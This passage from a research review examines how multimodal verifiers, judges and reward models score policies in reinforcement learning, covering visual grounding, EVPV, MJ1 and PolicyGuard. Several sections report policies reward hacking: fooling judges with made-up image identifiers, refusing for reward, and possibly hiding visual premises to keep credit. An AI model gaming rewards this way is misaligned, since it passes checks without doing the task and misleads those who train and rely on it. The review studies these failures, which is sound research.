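*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) studied a related shortcut in models that process both sound and pictures. Ma and Lin paired video clips that had opposite answers to a question such as "Is there a cello sound?", then combined the picture from one clip with the sound from the other. They measured the picture's share of the total effect on the answer, which should be 0 because the questions are only about sound. In HumanOmniV2, a released model trained with reinforcement learning, the picture's share was 0.498, so the picture mattered about as much as the sound.

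They then considered a reward for the right behavior, which the model would earn only if swapping the sound reversed its preferred answer and swapping the picture did not. Before training with this reward, they sampled four complete responses to each of 179 prompts and rescored each response's answer with different sounds and pictures. None of the responses met the conditions, so the reward would always have been zero. Once the model had written its reasoning, its preference depended far more on that text than on the sound or picture.

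This result concerns a model's preference for its own answer, which naturally follows from the reasoning before it, while a verifier checks reasoning it did not write. But a verifier also gives its score after reading a finished argument for one conclusion, so the result is a reason to test whether the image can still change the score at that point. In a related setting, research from January 2026 found that a web agent's own account of its progress can sway the visual judges that assess it.

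Ma and Lin also tried rewards from judges. One judge graded the model's descriptions of the picture and of the sound, and the two grades had equal weight in the reward. But the judge gave credit for the visual description about three times as often as for the audio one. After training with this reward, the picture had a larger effect on answers to questions about sound, while the effect of the sound was unchanged. The judge's uneven grading had made the training favor visual evidence despite the equal weights.

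Ma and Lin trained a model directly on the mixed clips to prefer the answer that matched the sound, whatever the picture showed. This reduced the picture's share of the effect from 0.559 to 0.224 on held-out test questions. Adding the mixed clips to ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it by only about 0.02.

### Extracting visual facts before scoring

Researchers can make a verifier use the image by improving its training data or by changing the procedure so that the verifier needs a separate record of what the image shows. Wang, Guan and colleagues take the second approach with Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV).

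1. For each step, the policy states the visual fact that the step relies on, such as "the ace bar ends at 9", or states that there is none.
2. A separate model, the extractor, reads only the image and the question and writes a list of facts with a confidence for each. It does this once per problem.
3. A matching program gives each of the policy's claims a support value $p_j$ between 0 and 1. A number counts as supported if it is within 15% of the extracted value, measured relative to the claim.
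4. The program combines the $M$ support values into one reliability score for the whole solution.
5. A step verifier gives each step a reward between −1 and 1, and EVPV shrinks the rewards of steps that rely on the image if the reliability is low.

The reliability $r$ and the multiplier $\alpha$ are

$$r = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(p_j + 10^{-6})\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(r-0.5)}}$$

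Suppose the extractor correctly reads the two bars as 3 and 9, each with confidence 0.95. If the policy claims 3 and 9, then $r$ is 0.95, $\alpha$ is about 0.99, and a reward of 0.9 stays almost the same. If it claims 3 and 6, the second claim has no support, so $r$ falls to about 0.001, $\alpha$ to about 0.007, and the reward to roughly 0.006. One false premise removes almost all the reward for every visual step, including the correct ones. The 15% tolerance also allows some real errors, since a claim of 9 would pass if the extractor had read 8.

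A reward near zero is neutral, so EVPV withholds credit for a false premise without penalizing it. EVPV also weakens correct rejections. If the step verifier had scored the false step −0.9, the multiplier would raise the score to about −0.006.

Wang, Guan and colleagues tested the system on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions in which every step is labeled for correctness. Their verifier scored 67.46 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps), compared with 62.00 for VisualPRM. The table shows the results of changing the verifier's evidence.

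| Evidence available | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.46 |
| Image and an ordinary caption | 63.38 |
| Image, with an empty list of facts | 62.11 |
| Image and facts in scrambled form | 59.82 |
| Extracted facts, no image | 54.93 |
| Neither | 48.23 |
| Facts with a "drop-facts" corruption | 35.77 |

This verifier used the image, since removing it lowered performance by 12.5 points even though the extracted facts were still available. Li and colleagues found only small losses. The difference may be partly due to this verifier's test data, which did not come from its training set, so text-only shortcuts were less likely to work.

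Scrambled facts were worse than no facts, so bad text lowered the verifier's accuracy even when it had the image. Wang, Guan and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to incomplete evidence, but an empty list caused a drop of only 5.4 points, so missing facts cannot be the whole reason.

The benchmark classifications also do not measure the multiplier's effect. The multiplier is always positive, so it can shrink a reward but cannot change its sign, and the benchmark classifies a step by whether its reward is above or below zero. Any improvement in these classifications must therefore come from showing the extracted facts to the verifier. The paper confirms that outside judges received the facts as additional input. Six such judges improved by 0.7 to 6.9 points, and the model that had supplied the extractor's training data improved the most. None of the 27 variants that Wang, Guan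 and colleagues tested removes only the multiplier.

The multiplier can matter when the rewards are used to choose among complete solutions. With eight solutions per problem from the 38-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 policy, EVPV's verifier reached 55.2% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 50.7% for VisualPRM and 45.4% with no selection. Its advantage over VisualPRM was under one point for the two smaller policies. A method for checking visual premises should help most on the vision-only part of MathVerse, where the problem has to be read from the picture. On that part, EVPV was 6.3 and 6.6 points worse than VisualPRM with the smaller policies and 1.0 point better with the largest.

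Errors could also come from the extractor and from the policy, which decides which steps count as visual. When annotators checked the extractor's output on 534 problems, they found that the image supported 82% of the listed facts and that the list included 92% of the facts a solution needed. For relations such as "parallel" or "equal", only 74% of the listed facts were correct. In an audit of 1,780 steps, policies failed to declare 5.9% of the steps that needed the image, but those policies were not being trained on the resulting rewards. A policy in training could learn to declare no visual premise for a doubtful step, because the step would then keep its full reward.

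### Recording observations before checking claims

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) uses a single judge to compare two responses in five stages: the judge describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks those claims against its descriptions, evaluates both responses on set criteria, and scores each from 1 to 10. Describing the images first matters because models tend to attend less to an image as they write more text, and an ordinary judge gives its score at the end.

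They first tried the five stages as a prompt, without training the model. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, which tests how well judges match human preferences, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 image-editing examples and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 visual-reasoning examples. These gains of 3.8 and 1.7 points are small for samples of this size, since two independent samples of 500 would differ by about 3 points by chance. Comparing the prompts on the same examples is more precise, but the paper gives no error bars.

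Kumar, Feng and Tang then trained the judge, first on example judgments and then with GRPO, rewarding it for following the format, choosing the right response and being consistent. To check consistency, they swapped the two responses along with the judge's notes about them, deleted its evaluation and scores, and had it write these again. The judge earned the consistency reward if it still preferred the same response. Before this, it had chosen the first response about twice as often as the second.

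The trained judge, also called MJ1, reached 77.0% on the full benchmark, up from 58.5% for the base model and just above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. On the visual reasoning part, which is closest to scoring solution steps, it scored 76.4%, below Gemini's 79.5%.

The ablations cover only the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the 18.5-point improvement came from the observations, the consistency reward or the 70,000 training examples. In one ablation, the untrained judge followed the five stages with the right images, images from other examples, or a blank gray square. It was most consistent when it saw the right images and least consistent when it saw the wrong ones, and its accuracy fell close to chance with either the wrong images or the blank square. This is good evidence that the untrained judge used the images on this benchmark. It doesn't show that the consistency reward taught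 the trained judge to use them more, because a judge that scored only the text of the responses would also change its preference when the responses were swapped.

MJ1's judge also has both responses in its input when it writes its observations. A response's count of six balls could influence those observations before any checking starts. EVPV's extractor doesn't have this problem because it never reads the policy's steps.

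### How much hiding the guidance can achieve

Suppose the policy follows wrong guidance, and the verifier checks the resulting step against the image with probability $u$. If it checks, it rejects the step. If it doesn't, it passes the step with a probability $h$ that depends on how convincing the text is. The wrong step then passes with probability

$$P_{\text{pass}} = (1-u)\,h$$

Hiding the guidance makes the text less convincing, but the policy's step may still be fluent and confident. As an invented example, if $u$ is 0.5 and hiding the guidance lowers $h$ from 1 to 0.9, the pass rate falls only from 50% to 45%. If hiding the guidance also makes the verifier look at the image more often, raising $u$ to 0.8, the pass rate falls to 18%. The example illustrates why hiding the guidance helps grounding only if the verifier then looks at the image.

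None of the experiments in this section tested whether a verifier relies more on the image when it doesn't see the guidance. They varied the image, the training data or the judging procedure, but not the guidance. A verifier with less text would plausibly depend more on the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) found that when captions in the prompt gave the answer away, a policy earned its reward without learning to use the image. But the verifier sees the policy's own steps with or without the guidance, and those steps also describe the image.

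A designer could combine separate views with an extractor like EVPV's. The extractor would read the image and question and write a record before the conversation starts, and the verifier would compare each step with that record. Neither the guidance nor the policy's repetition of it could influence the record. But if the extractor and verifier share a visual weakness, the record may contain the same misreading as the guidance.

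Edited images like Khanbayov and Kurban's would improve a test that scores wrongly guided steps with and without showing the verifier the guidance. Researchers could edit each image so that the step became correct, then compare the scores for the original and edited images. If separate views improve grounding, the difference between the two scores should be larger when the guidance is hidden. If hiding the guidance only makes the verifier stricter, both scores would fall and the difference between them would stay the same.

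## Training runs that vary what the reward can check

Tests on fixed solutions can't show which of a verifier's mistakes a policy will learn to exploit. Several groups have trained policies under rewards with different access to the image, the right answer and the policy's reasoning. Their results show what policies learn when a reward can't check something, but they are only indirect evidence about which input a verifier should see, because none of the groups compared a verifier with and without the policy's instructions.

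### Adding a reference answer, then visual evidence

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, to decide whether to answer or refuse a request about an image. In the main data, each request had the label benign or risky. They used GRPO with three rewards:

- The refusal reward reads the risk label and searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot". Refusing a risky request earns +3 and answering it −3, while answering a benign request earns +1.5 and refusing it −1.5.
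- The reference reward shrinks those scores and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer.
- The evidence reward also credits words from a list of what the image shows, and penalizes content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, judged whether each policy response was a reward hack, given the image, the request, the risk label and a reference response. The table shows the percentage of responses it flagged.

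| Policy size | Refusal reward | Reference reward | Evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The reference reward lowered the hacking rate at every size. Yao and colleagues attribute the high rates in the first column to an incentive to refuse. A policy that couldn't tell whether a request was risky would get a higher average reward by refusing once the chance that the request was risky passed one third. But GRPO weakens that incentive because it divides out the size of the reward gap within each group.

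Length may be another cause. All three rewards subtract 0.01 per word and add 0.1 if the response has more than five words. Under the refusal reward, a careful 60-word answer to a benign request therefore gets 1.0 and a vague 10-word answer gets 1.5. If every response in a group answers the request, their rewards differ almost entirely because of length, and GRPO will favor the vague ones. The reference reward counteracts this, because raising the share of reference words in a response from 20% to 40% adds about 0.56, enough to offset the penalty for 55 more words.

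Larger models hacked less under every reward, but the refusal reward was still not safe for them. In a separate comparison, the judge scored 54.9% of the 32B model's responses after training with the refusal reward below those the model gave before reinforcement learning. With the reference reward, the figure was 26.4%.

Yao and colleagues also looked at only the cases where the training reward preferred the new response to the old one. Hacks were more common among these cases than overall at both 2B and 32B, under the refusal and reference rewards. The policies were therefore gaining reward disproportionately through responses the judge rejected.

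The evidence reward did worse than the reference reward at all four sizes, although it could check more. Its list has about 19 entries per image. A response that mentions five of them gains about 0.38, whatever it claims about them, so a sentence that says the wrong person is holding the knife earns the same credit as a true one. A true observation loses points if its words aren't on the list.

The differences are small, however. At 2B, the increase from 25.5% to 27.7% is about seven of the 320 test responses, a gap that chance alone could produce. The agreement across four sizes makes chance less likely, though all four used the same test cases. The data with added ambiguous requests give stronger evidence, because there the 2B rate rose from 30.6% with the reference reward to 36.7% with the evidence reward.

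These rates do not directly measure grounding. The judge's instructions for the safety task list five signs of hacking, which cover generic answers, needless refusals and responses that only look safe. The list does not include false statements about the image, so a specific, helpful answer that misreads the picture might not count as hacking.

For a second task, answering questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with a model that read the image, question and response and judged whether the image supported the response's claims. The hacking rate was 8.5% with this verifier, compared with 10.0% with the reference reward. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and harms when it isn't. That is plausible, but they changed the task and the verifier together. Charts may be easier to check than photographs of risky situations, and a word list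 might have helped on charts too. Testing both verifiers on both tasks would separate these explanations.

Another weakness of the chart result is that Qwen3-VL-235B both judged grounding during training and measured the hacking rate afterward. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's blind spots would also appear to hack less. The drop is also only 1.5 points, less than the standard error for two independent samples of 500 charts.

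A policy can also hack a judge that sees images. *VIG-RL* (2026) trained a policy to find images and insert them into its answers. With a multimodal judge as the only reward, the text score reached 80.5, but the F1 score for choosing the right images was 0.0, because the policy wrote fluent text around made-up image identifiers. An exact-match rule alone also did poorly, with an F1 of 22.0, so the final system uses a judge for the text and a rule for the images. Few claims about what a picture shows can be checked as easily as whether an identifier exists.

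### A verifier that grades reasoning without the image

If a verifier can't check an image reliably, a designer might have it check only the reasoning. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) did this for memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together. In one example, a picture of a printer printing banknotes and the caption "make quick cash" together promote counterfeiting.

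The policy first describes the picture and caption, then explains what they mean in combination, and finally gives a verdict of harmful or benign. A text-only model with 4 billion parameters reads the caption and everything the policy wrote, but not the image or the correct label. It gives up to three points for each of three things: connecting a specific visual detail to specific words, relying only on evidence the policy has stated, and reaching a verdict that follows from the reasoning. Its instructions forbid it to judge whether the description is true. The total reward is

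$$R = R_{\text{out}} + 0.4\,c\,R_{\text{res}}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, $R_{\text{res}}$ is the verifier's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0.25 for a wrong one. Correct verdicts therefore earn between 1 and 1.4, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.9, so good reasoning can't make up for a wrong verdict.

This verifier can catch a misquoted caption, a conclusion based on evidence the policy never mentioned, or a verdict that contradicts the argument, but not a fluent false description. Suppose one response describes the printer correctly but explains the counterfeiting briefly, and scores six points out of nine. Another invents a masked robber, argues carefully that the meme encourages theft, and scores all nine. Both verdicts are correct, but the first response earns about 1.27 and the second 1.4. If every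 verdict in the group is correct, GRPO would then reinforce the invented description.

Saha and colleagues trained three models with and without the verifier's part of the reward. The table shows the change in scores when they added it. Macro-F1 is out of 100. Another model scored visual grounding from 0 to 3 by comparing the reasoning with explanations that people had checked.

| Policy | Macro-F1, same dataset | Macro-F1, other datasets | Visual grounding |
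|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.2 → 85.2 | 54.7 → 53.6 | 2.65 → 2.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.8 → 96.9 | 62.6 → 62.7 | 2.56 → 2.67 |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.3 → 90.6 | 55.5 → 53.9 | 2.65 → 2.69 |

Visual grounding did not get worse, so there is no sign that the policies learned to invent scenes. But the test had only 96 memes, and a rise from 2.65 to 2.69 amounts to about four extra points across all of them. The largest gains were in explaining why a meme was harmful, where Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 0.19. That is consistent with what the verifier could check, and also with the models' weakness before training, when they mostly described the pictures correctly but had trouble combining them with the captions. An image-blind verifier is riskier on crowded charts, where reading the picture is the hard part.

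On other datasets, the full method also scored higher than ordinary training on labels, by 2.5 points on average when Saha and colleagues leave out one training dataset with inconsistent labels. But in the table, the verifier adds nothing measurable to performance on other datasets, which suggests the verdict reward produced most of that gain. The verifier did help when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained and tested on the same dataset of memes about COVID-19, where macro-F1 was 55.0 with the verdict reward alone and 77.0 with the verifier added. Training on labels had given 74.2, so the verifier may mainly have prevented reinforcement learning from making the model worse.

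### Testing whether a description is enough

A text-only verifier can guard better against false descriptions if it has the answer key. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote its observations and its reasoning in separately marked passages. A 14-billion-parameter text-only model then received the question and the observations, but not the image or the policy's reasoning. The observations earned a reward of 1 if the model could reach the correct answer from this input, and 0 otherwise.

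In the chart example from the start, the correct readings of 3 and 9 lead to the right sum of 12. If the policy writes 3 and 6, the text model adds them to get 9, and the observations receive no reward, however fluent they are. The check also catches observations that leave out a bar.

But sufficient observations can still be false. A policy also passes if it swaps the bars and reads them as 9 and 3, or if it gets both right and invents a third bar that the question doesn't ask about. The policy can also include the answer in its observations. In an example from Wang, Xu and colleagues, the question is which of four company logos is missing from some slides, and the policy's observations include the statement that AWS is missing and must be the correct answer. A text model can copy that answer without any other visual detail, so passing the test is weak evidence that the policy used the slides.

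*Seeing with You* (2026) adds a safeguard against such leaks. It rewards a caption according to how often a solver that reads it gets the right answer, but cancels the reward if another language model finds that the caption gives the answer away. This safeguard is harder to apply when the observation is the answer. If the question is how many balls are in a bucket, an honest caption has to include the count.

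The first part of the method is the reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer plus 0.3 for sufficient observations. In the second part, Wang, Xu and colleagues adjust the advantage for the words in the observations when the final answer is wrong. An advantage of −0.5, for example, becomes −0.4 if the observations were sufficient and −0.6 if they weren't, to keep the policy from unlearning good observations because of bad arithmetic. They tested the two parts separately. The first three benchmarks in the table depend on finding details in large images or infographics, and MathVista depends more on reasoning.

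| Training signal | V* | InfoVQA | HRBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 79.7 | 82.3 | 70.1 | 74.4 |
| Plus reward for sufficient observations | 83.1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| Plus adjusted penalties | 86.6 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 73.8 |

The observation reward alone added 2.0 to 3.4 points on the visual benchmarks, and the adjusted penalties added another 1.7 to 3.5. Scores on MathVista hardly changed. Accuracy on the visual benchmarks, unlike a reasoning score, would be hard to raise by writing more fluent descriptions, so these gains are fairly good evidence that the policy learned to extract more from images.

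Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the verifier against the majority view of three people on 979 sets of observations, and the two agreed in 86% of cases. The verifier rejected 14% of the observations that people found sufficient and passed 13% of those they found insufficient. But the people didn't see the images either. They judged whether the text was enough to reach the answer, so the comparison doesn't measure how often sufficient observations were true.

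Vision-SR1, the method in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), has the policy evaluate its own visual descriptions and uses the result as a reward. Results were worse overall without this reward, but the same test also removed the procedure for combining several rewards, so it can't show how much the visual reward contributed.

A check for sufficient observations would remove one way guidance can bias a score, because the text model never reads the guidance directly. The policy could still copy a correct number from the guidance and present it as an observation, and the number would pass even if the policy had not read it from the bar.

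### Reward models, individual judges and group ranking

Jia and colleagues compared three ways of scoring reasoning in addition to the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same problems for the same number of training steps, changing only the reward. The first reward came from a model that saw the image and marked each reasoning step true or false. The second came from a text-only judge that gave each solution a score between 0 and 1. The third used the same judge model to rank all the correct solutions to a problem together.

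Each correct solution gets one point for every correct solution ranked below it and half a point for each tie. This total is then divided by the number of other correct solutions. If A ranks first, B and C tie, and D ranks last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Jia and colleagues subtract the mean, which leaves +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, and add the result to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The final rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers get 0.

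The table shows average results over five benchmarks, in percent. "Correct and consistent" leaves out correct answers whose reasoning led to a different answer, like the solution that derived −11 but answered 10.

| Training reward | Correct | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Final answer only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Plus reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Plus individual judge | 53.8 | 52.3 |
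| Plus group ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the policy more accurate, but almost all of the gain came from answers its reasoning did not support. Consistent accuracy peaked at about 51% within the first 30 steps and fell to 47.4% by step 140. Later in training, the share of all solutions with inconsistent reasoning rose from 6% to 19%.

The reward model kept inconsistency from growing much, but consistent accuracy still leveled off and then fell. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the policy changing during training while the reward model did not. A reward model learns from solutions that other policies wrote earlier. As the new policy develops its own ways of writing, more of its solutions differ from those examples, and the scores become less reliable.

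*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) gives this explanation some indirect support. A judge built as a small add-on to the 7-billion-parameter policy, and trained on that policy's own answers, picked better answers than a 27-billion-parameter external judge on 12 of 14 test sets. The external judge did better on the other two, a counting test and a test with tables. But both judges chose among answers from the untrained policy, so the result shows that familiarity with a policy's answers helps a judge but doesn't show what happens as the policy changes.

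A changing policy can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only judge was also frozen and its scores remained useful. That judge was a larger, more general model, which may have made it better at scoring unfamiliar solutions. The reward model's prompt may also have contributed. For each new step, it repeats the earlier steps with an approving reply after each one, apparently regardless of the model's verdict. The earlier experiments on judges suggest that such a record could affect the next verdict, but Jia and colleagues did not test a prompt without it.

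Group ranking prevents a wrong answer from earning as much as a correct one, an advantage that doesn't depend on comparing solutions. According to the published formula, the reward model and the individual judge can give up to 1 point to a solution with a wrong answer, so a wrong answer with highly rated reasoning can earn as much as a correct answer with poorly rated reasoning. The ranking judge also reads the reference answer, while the individual judge does not. The 2.4-point difference in consistent accuracy could come from any of these changes.

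The same problem affects a test of stability. When Jia and colleagues scored the same solutions four times, the average variance of the reward was 0.026 for the individual judge and 0.016 for group ranking. But the ranking reward is always 0 for wrong answers, which lowers its average variance even if the rankings are no steadier.

The two text-only judges did better than the reward model that saw the image, even though the individual judge was told not to count a detail as an error merely because it must have come from the picture. But the main measure is whether the reasoning matches the answer, which a reader can usually check without the image. A solution that invents a visual fact and argues consistently from it to the correct answer counts as a success. These results therefore favor text-only judges for making reasoning consistent, but don't show whether they make it better grounded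 in the image.

### Higher accuracy with less use of the image

Experiments that swap the image can show whether a model relies on it, which answer accuracy can hide. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three released versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical images: the base model and two versions trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, one on text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images. Each model answered 400 questions from four benchmarks with the right image, with a gray image and with an image from another question.

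Training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, a gain of only nine answers, which could easily be chance. Image sensitivity, the share of answers that changed when the model saw another question's image, fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. This fall is the more reliable result because it amounts to 34 answers and occurred on all four benchmarks.

Zafar and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as one that ignored the image. That inference is too strong, because many of the questions have few possible answers. If the question is whether a liver is normal, a model that reads every scan perfectly will often give the same answer for two patients. Sensitivity is more useful for comparing models on the same questions than for estimating how many answers ignored the image.

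The clearest case is PMC-VQA, whose training questions the image-trained model had learned from. Training raised accuracy from the base model's 50% to 57% with the right image, and from 25% to 44% with the wrong one. The larger gain with the wrong image suggests that the model had mostly learned patterns in the questions and answers. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an account of the study from its authors' research network, traces this to the reward, which credits a correct answer whether it comes from the image or from the wording.

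The reasoning showed little sign of the change. The image-trained model made specific visual claims in 70% of its responses, compared with 68% for the base model. When it made such claims, its answer stayed the same with a different image 61% of the time, up from 54.5%. A text-only verifier would receive detailed observations in both cases and could not determine which of them affected the answer.

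Other experiments show that policies can improve on image benchmarks without learning to use images. When Jia and colleagues trained their policy on arithmetic problems without pictures, its average accuracy on the five image benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0%. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, training without images produced about half the usual gain for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly four fifths for a 7-billion-parameter one. Long training with real images could even weaken grounding while the benchmark gains remained.

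To fix this, the researchers in that study changed the problems and kept the reward. They made scenes that all came with the same question, which never named the target, so the policy had to find it in the image. With ordinary rewards for a correct answer and the right format, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the target rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, even though the test scenes were more crowded than those in training. Training on gray images produced almost none of this gain in any of four runs.

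When a problem can't be solved without the image, grading against an answer key indirectly tests whether the policy used the image, even though the grading requires only the answer. An experiment comparing shared and separate input views would also need such problems. If the policy could answer from the wording alone, its accuracy might rise equally under both views, even if it had learned to look at the image under only one of them.

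## The case for giving the verifier the policy's instructions

Some of what a policy writes is right or wrong only because of what someone told it to do. A verifier that hasn't seen those instructions can't tell whether a reply broke them, however well it reads the image. The best examples for giving the verifier and the policy different inputs avoid this problem because they concern facts that no instruction can change, such as where a bar in a chart ends.

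### A correct step that looks wrong

In the earlier chart, the tin bar for "ruling" ends at 3 and the ace bar at 9. Suppose the ace bar is hatched, the legend marks hatched bars as forecasts, and the policy's system prompt requires totals to exclude forecasts. The user asks for the total for "ruling", and the policy correctly writes 3. A verifier that sees only the image, the question and the policy's steps will probably add the two bars, get 12 and reject the step.

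If two of four sampled solutions follow the rule and the other two answer 12, this verifier scores them 0, 0, 1 and 1. The GRPO advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so training teaches the policy to break the rule. An answer key written with the rule in mind would catch the wrong total, but it would not help with rules about how the policy reaches its answer, such as a requirement to name the bars before adding them.

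Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, give a formula for what a verifier loses in such cases. Let $A$ be the action it sees, $H$ the history it doesn't see, and $p(H,A)$ the probability that the action is allowed, given both. If the verifier answers with a probability and its loss is the squared error, the lowest average loss it can reach without $H$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,\text{Var}(p(H,A) \mid A)\,]$$

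The first term would remain even if the verifier read everything. The second is the extra loss from leaving out the history. Suppose half of the steps that give a total of 3 for this chart come from prompts with the forecast rule, and that 3 is correct only under that rule. A verifier that can't see the rule can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, for a loss of 0.25, while one that reads the rule could reduce the loss to zero. If every prompt contained the rule, the second term would be zero, and the verifier could learn the rule once or find it in its own prompt.

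Like Good's result on free information, this theorem describes an ideal judge, so it can't show that a real verifier would use the history well. It does help identify which instructions matter to the verifier. An instruction matters if the same step, on the same image and question, would be right under one version of it and wrong under another.

### Rules, criteria and guidance

Standing rules and formats easily pass this test. They cover things like the form of the answer, when the policy may use a tool, and whether forecasts count. They are also the safest instructions to show, because someone wrote them before training and they can't contain the verifier's own mistakes about a particular image. When the rules are the same for every problem, the designer can copy them into the verifier's prompt and still hide the guidance. Doing this might have prevented the false rejection at the start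 of the baseball problem. When the rules differ between problems, the verifier needs the relevant part of each system prompt.

The user's criteria, such as the level of detail and the intended reader, matter in the same way. If they are in the question, the verifier sees them whether or not it gets the policy's full input. But they may reach the policy through a saved preference or an earlier conversation, and a verifier that never receives them will score answers by its own default criteria instead.

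Guidance is harder to classify because it mixes claims with requests. "The ace bar ends at 6" is a false claim about the image, and telling it to the policy doesn't make it true, so a verifier that checks the truth of the policy's readings gains nothing from seeing it. "Read only the ace bar for now" is a request, and it explains why the policy replied "9" to a question about a total. A verifier that scores whether a step is complete or relevant has good reason to see that request. A designer could show the verifier the requests and remove the claims, though an instruction like "use 6 for the ace bar" is both.

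If a hint available only during training gives the policy a value, and the policy uses it without reading the chart, a verifier that has seen the hint may accept the step. The policy won't have the hint after deployment, so it is arguably more useful for the verifier to reject the step as unsupported.

### Scoring against a stated preference

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces reward models that read a written criterion along with the question and the responses. One example asks what techniques a painting uses to convey emotion. One response discusses brushstrokes and contrasts of blue and yellow, and the other compares the picture to a restless dream. The first is better if the criterion is art-historical accuracy, and the second if it is emotional effect for a public exhibition. A reward model that can't see the criterion has to give the same verdict under both criteria,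 so it is wrong under at least one of them.

Including the criterion in the input was not enough to make a reward model use it well. Jin and colleagues trained one version on about 248,000 general preference pairs and another on the same pairs plus 69,000 with written criteria. They tested both on pairs that people had labeled according to a stated criterion. The first version was 58.7% accurate and the second was 65.4% accurate. On questions about images, accuracy was 49.8% for the first and 60.2% for the second. The second version also had more training data, which may account for part of the difference.

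Existing judges were less accurate when a criterion conflicted with their default preference. Jin and colleagues first recorded which response each judge preferred with no criterion. They then compared its accuracy on pairs where that preference matched the correct label with its accuracy on pairs where it didn't. Accuracy was 26.3% lower on the second group for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though some of those pairs may have been harder for other reasons. Still, a designer who shows a verifier the policy's instructions should check that its scores change when the instructions do.

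These results concern the standard for judging, which the responses had not been written to meet. They therefore support giving the verifier the user's criteria, but don't address whether it should read corrections made during a solution. The same is true of *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a verifier to decide whether an image matches a prompt. The verifier needs the prompt, but that prompt is the user's request, which both sides of this dispute would show it.

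### Reading the rules and the whole conversation

Kang and colleagues' own system, PolicyGuard, comes closer to giving the verifier everything the policy sees. It checks text-only customer service agents, which must follow a company's rules when they book or change flights. Before an agent's action takes effect, a verifier receives the action, the rules, a checklist generated from the rules, and the conversation so far. It either allows the action or blocks it with a short message about what is missing.

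The main test had 50 airline tasks, and the verifier was always the same model as the agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts. ToolGuard is an earlier system that checks the details of the action with fixed code and can't read the conversation.

| Agent | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
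| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

ToolGuard differs from PolicyGuard in more than its input, so an ablation is better evidence. Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the input of a simpler version of PolicyGuard that had the rules but no checklist. On tasks where the agent was supposed to make a change, its success rate per attempt fell from 26% to zero, across 104 attempts. On tasks where it was supposed to refuse, success rose slightly, from 95.8% to 99.0%. A booking is allowed only after the customer confirms it, and without the conversation the verifier could not determine whether that had happened, so it blocked everything.

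That is strong evidence for showing a verifier the context, but the extra input did not always help. When the verifier had the conversation and the rules but no checklist, the GPT 5.4 agent made the required change in all four attempts on only 2 of 26 tasks, compared with 5 when it had no verifier. Adding the checklist brought this back to 5, so the whole 12-point gain for GPT 5.4 came from better refusals.

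In a second ablation, Kang and colleagues kept the checklist and the conversation but removed the original rules. The verifier then blocked 60% of actions, up from 44%, and success per attempt on tasks that required a change fell from 44% to 29%. The comparison may overstate the value of the rules, because the version without them also had to block an action if any checklist item was unmet, while the full version treated the checklist as advice.

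False claims in a conversation can also mislead a verifier that reads it. On the 24 tasks that called for a refusal, PolicyGuard with GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on every task. When the simulated customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, it succeeded in all four attempts on only 21 tasks. The agent without a verifier did so on 18 tasks with or without the false claim, so PolicyGuard still did better.

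Much of this should carry over to standing rules in visual tasks, but it applies less well to guidance, because a customer's consent exists only in the conversation, while the height of a bar is in the image. The ablation also removed the whole conversation, including what the customer had said, so it can't show whether the verifier would do better or worse without its own earlier messages. And PolicyGuard checks agents in use, so no policy was learning to exploit its mistakes. In Song's text experiment, where the prompt did not determine what counted as an error, a reviewer that also read the prompt did no better than one that didn't.

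### Verifiers and teachers that see more than the policy

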